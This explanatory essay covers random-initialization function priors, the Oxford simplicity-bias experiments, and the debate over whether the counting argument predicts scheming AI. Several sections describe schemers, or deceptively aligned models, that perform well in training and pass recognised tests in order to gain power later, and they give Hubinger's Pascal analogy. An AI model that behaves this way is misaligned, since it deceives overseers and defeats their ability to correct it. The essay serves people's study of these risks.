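# Random-initialization function priors as evidence about which goals training selects

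## What is a network's prior over functions, and what has it to do with an AI's goals?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The weights determine which output the network gives for each input, such as an image, a sentence or a row of bits. Engineers set the weights at random before training, a step called random initialization. The network's function prior, written P(f), is the probability that these random weights make it compute a particular function f.

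Starting in 2018, a group of researchers at Oxford estimated such priors for small networks and found that they are heavily biased toward simple functions. The finding has since become part of a dispute in AI safety about which goals an AI system will have after training, and in particular whether training is likely to produce systems that behave well only as a means to gaining power later. Random weights are far removed from the goals of a trained AI, so it is easiest to start with a network small enough to draw.

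### A network with two weights

The perceptron is one of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, multiplies a by a weight w₁ and b by a weight w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The input (0,0) always gives 0. The input (1,0) gives 1 when w₁ is positive, (0,1) gives 1 when w₂ is positive, and (1,1) gives 1 when w₁ + w₂ is positive.

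Each setting of the weights can be plotted as a point, with w₁ running across and w₂ running up. The three conditions correspond to three straight lines through the centre, which divide the plot into six wedges. All the points in a wedge give the same function. In the upper right quarter both weights are positive, and the network outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. In the lower left quarter it always outputs 0. The diagonal line halves each of the other two quarters, making four narrower wedges that give "copy a", "copy b", "a but not b" and "b but not a". Moving straight outward from the centre multiplies both weights by the same number, which never changes the function. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out that this holds for perceptrons of this kind with any number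 of inputs.

The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns each point on the sheet its function. The term comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). Here it maps infinitely many points to only six functions, and some functions take up more of the sheet than others. If random initialization draws both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The probability of a function is then its wedge's share of the full circle, which is 1/4 each for OR and "always 0" and 1/8 for each of the other four. Those six probabilities are this network's function prior.

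For a network of any size the definition is

$$P(f)=\int \mathbf{1}[f_\theta=f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where θ is the full list of weights, p(θ) is the probability density from which initialization draws them, and the bracketed term is 1 where the network with weights θ computes f and 0 everywhere else. In words, P(f) is the share of weight space on which the network computes f, with each region counted by how likely a random start is to land there. With many weights the integral is hopeless to do by hand. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead drew a large number of random weight settings and counted how often each function turned up.

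### How many functions there are

The functions in this example are Boolean functions, which take n bits and return one bit. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a function can assign either 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions. That is 16 functions for two input bits and 65,536 for four, which is enough bits for a black-and-white image of two by two pixels. For seven bits, the size that most of the experiments use, there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

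The two-weight perceptron can compute only 6 of the 16 functions. With a threshold, a third adjustable number added to the sum before it is compared with zero, it can compute 14. No single perceptron can compute the other two, XOR (exactly one input is 1) and its negation. A reader commenting on the blog post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated that when all three numbers are drawn uniformly from a cube centred on zero, "always 1" takes up 13/48 of the cube, OR 2/48 and AND 1/48.

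| Functions | Outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | P(f) for each |
|---|---|---|
| always 0; always 1 | 0000; 1111 | 13/48 |
| a; b; not a; not b | 0011; 0101; 1100; 1010 | 2/48 |
| OR; its negation | 0111; 1000 | 2/48 |
| a but not b; b but not a; their negations | 0010; 0100; 1101; 1011 | 2/48 |
| AND; its negation | 0001; 1110 | 1/48 |
| XOR; its negation | 0110; 1001 | 0 |

The two constant functions each get more than four times the 3/48 they would have if all 16 functions were equally likely, and every other function gets less than 3/48. But the table doesn't rank the functions purely by simplicity. AND is half as likely as OR, though it doesn't seem any more complicated. The difference comes from writing the inputs as 0 and 1. With inputs of −1 and 1, AND and OR are equally likely. So even in this tiny case, the prior depends partly on simplicity and partly on how the engineer happened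 to set things up.

### What "simple" means

Intuition is not enough to judge the simplicity of larger functions, so we need a measure. The usual ideal is Kolmogorov complexity. Writing out a function's outputs in a fixed order, as in the middle column of the table, gives a string of 0s and 1s, which has 128 characters for seven input bits. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print "01" repeated 64 times, but for a record of 128 coin tosses, there is usually no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. The length depends on the programming language, though for any two languages the difference never exceeds a fixed amount. That amount matters little for very long strings, but it can outweigh all other differences between strings of four characters, so the table above shows little about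 Kolmogorov complexity.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly for every string, so experimenters use stand-ins, most often Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how far a particular method can compress the string. Strictly, then, a finding that networks tend to compute "simple" functions means that they tend to compute functions that score low on the stand-in.

Simple strings are also rare. Ard Louis, one of the Oxford researchers, explains on a University of Oxford page that half of all strings of a given length can be shortened by at most one bit, and three quarters by at most two. A function picked uniformly at random from the 2¹²⁸ would therefore almost certainly be complex. A function prior has a simplicity bias if it instead gives individual simple functions far more probability than individual complex ones.

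### What training leaves open

To train a network, developers collect examples with known right answers and define a measure of the network's error on them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, takes a few examples at a time, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. After enough steps, large networks routinely get every training example right. A network's generalization is how it behaves on inputs outside the training set. A network that fits the training examples but does badly on new ones has overfitted.

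The perceptron with a threshold shows why fitting the examples is not enough. Suppose the training examples cover the inputs 00, 01 and 10, and the right answer is 0 each time. Exactly two functions fit, "always 0" and AND, and they differ only on the input 11, which was not among the examples. Now discard every function that fails to fit and keep the others in their old proportions. The result is the posterior,

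$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}\ \text{ if } f \text{ fits the training set } S,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where P(S) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. Here "always 0" gets (13/48)/(14/48), or 13/14, and AND gets 1/14. The examples cut the list down to two functions, but the odds of 13 to 1 between them come entirely from the prior. Are those good odds? That depends on what the developer wanted. If the right answer for 11 is 0, the bias toward the simpler function helps. If the developer wanted AND, it leads to the wrong function thirteen times out of fourteen.

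In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit such a training set perfectly. A learner that picks evenly among them does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Trained networks can do much better than chance when the target function is simple, so they must prefer some of these functions to others. Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed that this preference is the simplicity bias already present in the random network, and that it works because real-world data also tend to have simple structure. They were trying to explain why networks predict accurately, and others applied the idea to goals.

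### Equal scores, different goals

Training also leaves open what an AI system that pursues goals will do in new situations. The usual example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they placed the coin at random, the agent still headed skillfully for the end of the level and often skipped the coin. Training had produced the goal "go to the end" rather than "get the coin". The two call for the same moves on every training level, much as "always 0" and AND agree on three inputs out of four.

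*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) puts this more carefully. It calls a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behaviour there as pursuing that goal. Several goals may be consistent with everything a model does in training, and its behaviour may stop being consistent with the intended one when the setting changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that such failures can occur even when developers specify the goal perfectly. In the coin game, for example, the reward was for the coin, exactly as intended.

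*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sorts the possible results of training by motive. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, its goal might become getting gold coins, in which case Carlsmith calls it a "training saint". Its goal might instead become getting gold things in general, which would earn just as much reward if coins were the only gold things in training. The two goals would lead to different behavior around other gold things, such as gold cupcakes. Or the model might have some other goal and collect coins as part of a plan to achieve it.

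A model of that last kind is a schemer (here also called "deceptively aligned") if it understands the process that is training it and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, usually to serve some goal of its own. Carlsmith borrows a toy case from earlier work in which developers train a robot to go to place A, but its long-term goal is to go to place B. It goes to A for as long as training could still change its goal, and then goes to B. An aligned model has the goals its developers meant it to have, so a training saint is aligned only if the developers rewarded what they really wanted.

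Schemers are harder to deal with than the coin agent. If developers suspect that the coin agent is running to the end of the level rather than seeking the coin, they can move the coin, watch what the agent does, and add the new levels to the training set. A schemer that recognised such a test would go for the coin. More training examples may therefore fail to separate a schemer from an aligned model, and something other than the examples must at least partly determine which one training produces. The counting argument is an attempt to settle this by comparing how many models of each kind there are. The function prior instead describes which kind a randomly initialised network is more likely to be before it is trained on any data.

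### From random weights to goals

The Oxford experiments are reassuring about the goals of an advanced AI only if five claims hold, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Random networks favour simple functions. This is what the sampling experiments measure, on particular small networks and with particular measures of simplicity.
2. Training keeps that preference. SGD does not draw weights at random until some happen to fit; it moves step by step from one starting point. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed, informally, that it samples the weight settings with zero training error "close to uniformly".
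3. The preference holds in large models. A function on seven bits has 128 possible inputs, and a language model has more possible inputs than anyone could list.
4. The preference bears on goals. P(f) is a probability over input-output functions. A schemer and an aligned model do compute different functions, since they act differently on some inputs, but it doesn't follow that the model with the simpler goal computes the simpler function.
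5. The preference favours the goals that people want. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* comes close to asserting this outright when it describes deep learning as strongly biased toward networks that "generalize the way humans want".

Only the fifth claim addresses whether the prior favors schemers or non-schemers. Someone could accept the other four and become more worried, because there is also an argument that schemers have simpler goals, since almost any goal can motivate scheming and training can therefore select a very simple one. Carlsmith discusses this argument but gives it little independent weight.

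## What did sampling random networks on Boolean inputs find?

Most of the evidence that random networks favour simple functions comes from repeatedly sampling the weights of a small, untrained network and recording which Boolean function it computes.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The researchers checked that the network can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions for some setting of its weights, so a lopsided result couldn't be due to the network being unable to compute most of them. They then sampled up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

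If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly give ten billion different functions. Instead, the same functions kept coming up. Ranked from most to least frequent, they closely followed Zipf's law, in which the second item is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on:

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln N},\qquad N=2^{128}$$

Here r is a function's rank. Since ln N is about 89, the top function should get about 1% of all draws, compared with a fraction of 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. Changing the width of the weight distribution, or switching between a bell curve and a uniform distribution, made very little difference.

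Under this formula, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but the experiment measured only the most probable functions. A function that turns up once in 10¹⁰ draws should rank at about one hundred million, and all the functions ranked above it should together hold only about a fifth of the probability. Applying the formula to rarer functions is extrapolation. This extrapolation has some support because the formula has no adjustable constant. The factor ln N comes from requiring the probabilities of all 2¹²⁸ functions to add up to 1, and the measured probabilities are as high as they would be if the same law held for every function. However, a tail with a different shape could add up to the same total. With four input bits there are only 65,536 functions, few enough to sample the whole range, and Mingard and colleagues found some with probabilities far below 1 in 65,536.

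A smaller problem is that sampling can overestimate the probability of rare functions. In a run of 10⁸ draws, a function that appears once gets an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸, even if its true probability is a trillion times lower. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore left functions that appeared only once out of their main plots of probability against complexity.

### Scoring a truth table

To check whether the common functions were also the simple ones, the researchers measured each function's complexity. They wrote its 128 outputs as a string, in numerical order of the inputs, and computed the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity.

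The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into "words", where each new word is the shortest stretch that does not already occur earlier in the string. Take "01" repeated 64 times. The first word is 0 and the second is 1. Everything after that repeats what came before, so it counts as one last word, which makes three. A patternless string needs a new word every few characters. The score is

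$$K(x)=\log_2 n\cdot\frac{N_w(x)+N_w(\bar{x})}{2}$$

where n is the length of the string, N_w counts the words, and x̄ is the string read backwards. For 128 characters log₂ n is 7, so the repeated "01" scores 21. The two constant strings, all 0s and all 1s, score 7 by a special rule. The highest score that Mingard and colleagues saw in 10⁸ strings drawn uniformly at random was 179.

That number shows a fault in the measure. A 128-bit string never needs a program much longer than 128 bits, because the program can contain the string itself. Lempel-Ziv complexity therefore overstates complexity at the upper end of the scale. It also misses some kinds of structure. The binary digits of π score about as high as coin tosses, although a short program can print them. The score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function.

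Every function that appeared often in 10⁸ draws had a low complexity score. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that probability also correlated with several other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often its output changes when one input bit flips. The result is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the compression method.

Random networks favour functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s, a bias that Mingard, Skalse and colleagues had proved for simple perceptrons. The output strings of such functions compress well, so this bias could explain some of the preference for simple functions, but not all of it. Mingard and colleagues report that among functions with exactly as many 1s as 0s, the function "0101…", which just copies the last input bit, is much more common than the average.

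### A ceiling on probability

The researchers had expected some such pattern because of a theoretical result that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a broad class of input-output maps. Applied to networks, it is

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where a and b depend on the network and on the complexity measure, but not on the function f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have. The derivation has several conditions. The parameter-function map must itself be simple to describe, it must be nonlinear, and there must be many more weight settings than functions. It also must not produce mainly pseudorandom strings, which look complex to a compression program but aren't. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this last condition perhaps the least understood.

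The bound is only an upper limit, so it rules out functions that are both complex and probable but lets a simple function have any probability below that limit. Mingard and colleagues give an example with five input bits, where a function is a string of 32 characters. The string "0011" repeated eight times copies the fourth input bit, and "1001" repeated eight times outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. Both strings break into four words, which gives them the same complexity score of 20, and most people would call both rules simple. Yet the second never appeared in 10⁸ random networks.

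The rule "the last two bits are equal" is the negation of XOR applied to two of the five inputs, which a single perceptron cannot compute. It is also more sensitive to its inputs, since flipping either of the last two bits changes the output, whereas the copying function depends on only one bit. So the prior may depend on something like sensitivity, which usually but not always goes along with compressibility. Trained networks also have more trouble with functions like this.

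Mingard and colleagues point out that functions with probabilities far below the upper bound have little probability in total, because only a small fraction of weight settings can produce them. A random draw therefore usually gives a function whose probability is close to the bound. But any particular function could still be far below it, so the bound alone doesn't show that a network is likely to behave in a certain way because that behavior is simple.

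### Why the complexity levels come out nearly even

A random network is much more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one, but there are far more complex functions. The two effects roughly cancel, so it doesn't follow that a random network probably computes a simple function.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025) with a second prior, P(K), the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K. P(K) is the sum of P(f) over all functions of that complexity.

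Suppose for the moment that complexity is measured on an ideal scale, as program length in bits. There are 2ᴷ possible programs of length K, so there are about 2ᴷ functions at level K, and going up one level doubles the number of functions. Suppose also that each function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so that going up one level halves it. With twice as many functions that are each half as likely, the total stays the same:

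$$P(K)\approx 2^{K}\times c\,2^{-K}=c$$

With 128 levels, each level gets 1/128 of the probability, or about 0.8%.

Zipf's law gives the same result. Roughly 2ᴷ functions are simpler than a given function at level K, so its rank r is roughly 2ᴷ, and a probability proportional to 1/r is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. Summing the formula directly also shows that the functions ranked between 2ᴷ and 2ᴷ⁺¹ together hold a share of the probability of about ln 2 / ln 2¹²⁸ = 1/128, for every K.

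The published experiment used a larger network than the 2018 one, with ten layers of 40 units, and took 10⁸ random draws. At the ordinary weight setting, P(K) was nearly flat. It could not be exactly flat because Lempel-Ziv complexity is not the ideal scale, and the detailed shape of P(K) changes with the complexity measure.

A random network is about as likely to compute a function from the upper half of the complexity scale as from the lower half. Even a noticeable probability for the lower half is surprising, because a function picked uniformly at random would fall in the lower half of the ideal scale about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ tries.

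### A strong bias that still overfits

Mingard and colleagues set out to fix a weakness in the 2018 experiments. A ReLU network's bias toward simplicity hardly changes with the distribution of its weights. (Leaving aside the added thresholds, scaling all the weights together doesn't change the function, just as in the two-weight perceptron.) The researchers in 2018 therefore couldn't vary the bias to see whether generalization changed with it, and some other property of the network might have explained why it generalized.

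They avoided this by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1. A tanh network's behavior depends on the size of its weights. Similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer if the weights are small. With large weights, in what physicists call the chaotic regime, small differences grow with each layer until two inputs that differ in a single bit can give unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from bell curves with standard deviations, here called spreads, from 1 to 8.

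The prior was almost the same as that of a ReLU network at a spread of 1, but complex functions dominated at a spread of 8. In the preprint by Mingard and colleagues, every function plotted for ten layers at this spread came up only once in 10⁸ draws.

This second network is still strongly biased toward simple functions. The researchers estimate that it gives each of the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the mean probability. The mean is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each would still turn up only about once in 30 trillion draws. Nobody has observed this directly, and the estimate comes from extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot. With five input bits, the researchers could observe the simplest functions at spread 8, and there P(K) did grow exponentially with K, which makes the extrapolation more believable.

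We can use the ideal scale to work out how a factor of 10²⁵ can be too little. Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^(−2K/3) instead of 2^(−K). The simplest function then has about 10²⁵ times the mean probability, which makes this a reasonable stand-in for the spread-8 network. The table gives the share of total probability that falls on three of the 128 levels.

| Level K | Functions at that level | Share with no bias | Share if P(f) ∝ 2^(−K) | Share if P(f) ∝ 2^(−2K/3) |
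|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.8% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 64 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.8% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 120 | 1 × 10³⁶ | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |

Under the weaker bias, each extra bit of complexity makes a function less likely by a factor of only about 1.6, while the number of functions doubles, so the ten most complex levels together have 90% of the probability. Even an enormous ratio between the probabilities of two individual functions doesn't determine what kind of function a random network will compute, because that also depends on how many functions there are of each kind.

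The difference mattered greatly after training on 64 of the 128 inputs. Mingard and colleagues chose target functions of varying complexity and trained the networks from 1,000 random starts for each target, stopping each run when the network got all 64 examples right. They used a variant of SGD that trains more often on the examples the network does worst on. Valle Pérez and colleagues had devised it because ordinary SGD often failed to fit the training examples.

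On the other 64 inputs, the spread-1 network did far better on simple targets than an unbiased learner, which picks evenly among the functions that fit. The function it found most often was typically simpler than the target. The spread-8 network did significantly worse on the same simple targets and typically found functions more complex than the target. This is classical overfitting, since the network had learned one of the many complicated functions that happen to agree with the training examples. As the targets became more complex, the gap between the networks narrowed, and both did poorly on very complex targets.

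A further test used 100 training inputs and a single target. Among 10⁴ solutions, the researchers found none with a complexity below about 70 for the spread-8 network and none above about 70 for the spread-1 network. They then discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit and gradually raised the limit. The unbiased learner did best when the limit equaled the target's complexity, and its error grew steadily as the limit rose further. Raising the limit past that point made little difference for the spread-1 network because it rarely found complex solutions.

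Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ possible targets, every learning method gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so a method that beats chance on simple functions must do worse than chance on others. Networks can do worse than chance on parity, for example, where the output depends on whether the input contains an even or odd number of 1s. Since nearly all functions are complex, a very slight loss on each of them is enough to offset a large gain on the few simple ones.

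The comparison is good evidence that the prior makes the difference, and much better evidence than the 2018 correlation, but larger starting weights also change the course of training. According to the preprint, the chaotic network in the five-bit version of the experiment starts at complex functions and never reaches the simple ones during training. The result would look much the same whether the cause was a weak prior or an unlucky starting point. However, the researchers got similar results from calculations that don't involve gradient descent.

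### Is the theorem behind the bound trivial?

The bound is a relative of Levin's coding theorem of 1974, which concerns computer programs written by coin toss. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. A string whose shortest program has K bits therefore appears with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. Levin proved that the true probability is higher than this by at most a constant factor:

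$$2^{-K(x)}\le P_U(x)\le 2^{-K(x)+c}$$

For networks, random weights take the place of random programs, and only the upper bound, on the right-hand side, has a counterpart. Even this bound does not follow directly from Levin's theorem. Mingard and colleagues explain that Levin's proof of the upper bound works only for probabilities that no program can compute, and a network's function prior is computable. They describe the network bound as inspired by the theorem.

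Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, suspects in a footnote that the result is "fairly vacuous". The reason has to do with Huffman codes, which give short codewords to common items and long ones to rare items, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. In such a code a function with probability P(f) gets a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. So there is always a way to describe a function f. First describe the network and the distribution of its weights, which takes some number of bits c, and then give the codeword for f. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

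$$K(f)\le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}+c,\quad\text{and therefore}\quad P(f)\le 2^{-K(f)+c}$$

These lines would hold for any distribution, not just one produced by neural networks, and a probable function counts as simple just because it is probable. Carlsmith adds that he hasn't investigated the result. He notes that Mingard maintains in a 2021 post that it is not trivial, but Carlsmith doesn't yet understand how.

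How much the bound rules out depends on the constant c. A distribution rigged to always produce one particular complex function would still satisfy the inequality, but only because describing the distribution would require describing the function, which would make c very large. An ordinary network is much easier to describe than a typical function on many inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the network's description grows only slowly with the number of input bits, while the length of the truth table doubles with each added bit. For large enough inputs, the bound therefore implies that an ordinary network cannot give a high probability to any very complex function.

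Seven-bit inputs are too small for the inequality to be informative. A function of seven bits has a 128-bit truth table, the size of sixteen characters of ordinary text. Describing a ten-layer network with normally distributed weights takes more than sixteen characters in any familiar programming language. The constant c is then larger than any function's complexity, so the inequality would permit any function to have a probability of 1 and did not guarantee what the Boolean experiments found.

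The bound also does not imply that there is any bias. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, which satisfies the inequality. Mingard and colleagues show that tanh networks approach this uniform prior as their depth, width and weight spread grow without limit. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical arguments do not prove that a map is biased, but only describe the form a bias will take if there is one.

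Carlsmith's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a theorem makes neural networks favour simple functions, but it doesn't apply to the measurements. The researchers found that the common functions have low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and they could have found otherwise, because that measure is defined without reference to networks or their weights. Carlsmith accepts this and calls the Lempel-Ziv results more substantive and interesting than the bound.

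### What the referees doubted

*Nature Communications* published its referees' reports and the researchers' replies as a *Peer Review File*. Referee 2 recommended rejection, and did so again after reading the reply. The referee objected that nobody uses a network with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units in practice, and said an accurate title would ask only whether networks of that size, on seven Boolean variables, show evidence of an inbuilt Occam's razor. The title was a question in the 2023 preprint but became a statement in the published version.

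Some of Referee 2's objections were mistaken, such as the insistence that Boolean functions output real numbers, but the complaint about scale is more serious. The researchers answered that physicists learned a great deal about magnets from the Ising model, which is far simpler than any real magnet, and that 2⁶⁴ functions fitting the same training set are enough to raise the question of why networks don't overfit. That is a fair answer about overfitting, but it gives less support for applying the measured prior to a very different system. The researchers also responded by adding a test with 128 input bits, in which an ordinary network again generalized on simple targets but not on complex ones.

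Referee 3 supported publication but had to ask twice before the researchers statistically compared the functions that trained networks found with those the prior predicted. Referee 4 had "mixed feelings" and thought that the experiments were sound but that existing theory on infinitely wide networks might already explain why large networks generalize. The researchers replied that this theory gives the size of a network's error on a task but doesn't explain why the network suits the task, and Referee 4 then recommended the paper.

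Referee 4 also asked why the experiments stopped at a seemingly arbitrary weight spread of 1. If P(K) were flat only at that value, the flatness would look like an artifact of the chosen spread. The researchers tested smaller spreads and found that P(K) stays approximately flat below 1. In a ten-layer network, it begins to noticeably favor complex functions at a spread of about 1.5, and they expect this to begin closer to 1 in deeper networks.

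## What is the counting argument for deceptive AI, and why was it compared to overfitting?

The crudest form of the counting argument assumes that training picks with equal probability among all the goals that fit the training examples, just as the unbiased learner in the Oxford experiments picks among functions. If far more of these goals would make a model a schemer than would not, such a pick will almost certainly produce a schemer.

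### The strict argument and the hazy one

Carlsmith considers a model that pursues goals, understands that it is in training, and gets high reward. His counting argument about the model's goal has four steps.

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
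2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It might want as many paperclips as possible over all of time, or staples, or happiness. In each case it has a reason to behave well in training, provided that behaving well really is a good way to gain power later.
3. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will probably select a schemer.

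The proviso in step 2 may be false. For example, training might keep changing the model's goal no matter how well the model behaves, so playing along would not protect it. The word "more" in step 3 is also imprecise. There are infinitely many possible goals, so Carlsmith notes that a rigorous version of the argument would need a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of goals.

In a cruder argument, a trained AI will probably have a bad goal because most possible goals are bad for people. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could build a car, since most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Carlsmith avoids part of this problem by counting only the models that remain after training selects for high reward. But counting them doesn't show how likely each one is. In the perceptron example, two functions fitted the training examples, and one was 13 times as likely as the other.

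Carlsmith calls the direct step from 3 to 4 the strict counting argument, and he doesn't endorse it. The step works if SGD is equally likely to select any individual model, but SGD might favor one class of models over another. He compares this to guessing where someone called Bob ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and no other kinds. If Bob is equally likely to pick any restaurant, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 10/11, or 91%. If he picks a cuisine first, the chance may be 50%, and if he much prefers Mexican food, it may be close to zero.

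Even a huge number of schemer-like goals might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ of them for every other goal that gets high reward. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel those odds, and a very large training run may take more than a million. But the steps only help if schemers do worse in training or gradient descent is less likely to select them for some other reason. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do, which uses computation that could have gone into the task.

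Carlsmith does endorse the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason why training won't produce one. The number of goals still matters in this version. A model could also behave well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility significant weight merely because nobody has ruled it out, since it requires one peculiar goal, whereas many different goals lead to scheming.

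Carlsmith describes the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal, and admits in a footnote that scheming may seem plausible to him mainly because the people around him take it seriously. The argument still matters a great deal to his conclusion, which puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through ordinary training on long real-world tasks. He thinks some version of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for expecting schemers.

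### Christ, Luther and Pascal

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave an earlier version in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He borrows an analogy in which God wants people to follow the Bible and finds three kinds of people who do so perfectly. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows the Bible because he is afraid of hell. The corresponding AI models all understand exactly what their developers want and behave perfectly in training, but only the Pascal models are deceptively aligned.

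Hubinger then counts how many of each kind there could be. There is only one Christ, because there is only one way to have exactly God's values. There are several Luthers, because a person can identify the Bible in several equivalent ways. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about it in the long term and expects punishment for disobedience.

Hubinger uses this count as a first estimate of simplicity. Suppose one model in every 1,024 is a Luther and one in every four is a Pascal. Narrowing the set of all models down to the Luthers takes 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but narrowing it down to the Pascals takes only 2. If training favors models that take few bits to specify, it favors the Pascals. (He then gives what he considers a slightly more concrete version of essentially the same argument, which compares only the simplest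 goal of each kind.)

Hubinger makes the counting argument in the part of his talk that assumes low path dependence, meaning that similar training runs end in much the same model whatever happens along the way. As part of his evidence for this assumption, he cites work by Mingard and colleagues at Oxford, which found that SGD and random sampling of weights favor similar functions. So he used these results in a case for expecting deception before others used the simplicity bias against the counting argument.

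For high path dependence, Hubinger compares the routes that training might take. His best guess is that gradient descent makes models deceptive by default whether path dependence is high or low, but he doesn't know how strongly. Developers might have to overcome a bias of 10 bits (odds of about a thousand to one) or 10,000 bits, which would probably require them to redesign training.

### The count for four-digit addition

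Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to Carlsmith in February 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which parodies the counting argument. To do well on new inputs, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to select one.

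Before deep learning, many people understandably assumed that a model with more adjustable parameters than data points would overfit. Belrose and Pope mention a 2006 textbook that uses polynomials to illustrate the problem. Infinitely many polynomial curves pass exactly through any set of points, and almost all of them predict further points very badly.

Their numerical example comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, who trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000 × 10,000, or 10⁸, possible problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one of these answers, right or wrong, to every problem, and the number of such functions is

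$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

One training set contained 992 problems. Getting all of them right fixes 992 of the answers and leaves the other 99,999,008 completely open, so the number of functions that fit is

$$19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}\approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

This number still has about 430 million digits, only about 4,300 fewer than the first. Exactly one of the functions it counts is addition.

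Now let the unbiased learner pick evenly among them. On each new problem it has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right, so it should get about 5,000 right out of nearly 100 million, or 0.005%. We can estimate its chance of getting at least half right by multiplying the number of ways to choose half of the N new problems, which is roughly 2ᴺ, by the probability of getting all the chosen ones right:

$$2^{N}\times\left(\frac{1}{19{,}999}\right)^{N/2}\approx 10^{-185{,}000{,}000},\qquad N=99{,}999{,}008$$

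Belrose and Pope report that standard high-precision software rounds the proportion of such functions to zero, yet the actual networks generalize to new addition problems.

The experiments also show why changing the numbers would not make the counting argument work. Caballero and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 144 to 1,008 problems and found a sharp break at around 415, beyond which performance on new problems improved much faster with additional data. For the unbiased learner, the chance of solving a new problem is 1 in 19,999 whether it has seen 144 others or 1,008, because picking evenly among functions assumes that examples carry no information about other problems.

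The count also leads to the wrong prediction about network size. A larger network can compute more functions, most of them bad, so by this count it should generalize worse. Belrose and Pope point out that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, at least when engineers adjust the starting weights and training step size to suit the width. Networks are also able to compute the bad functions, since researchers have deliberately trained some networks that fit their examples and fail on everything else.

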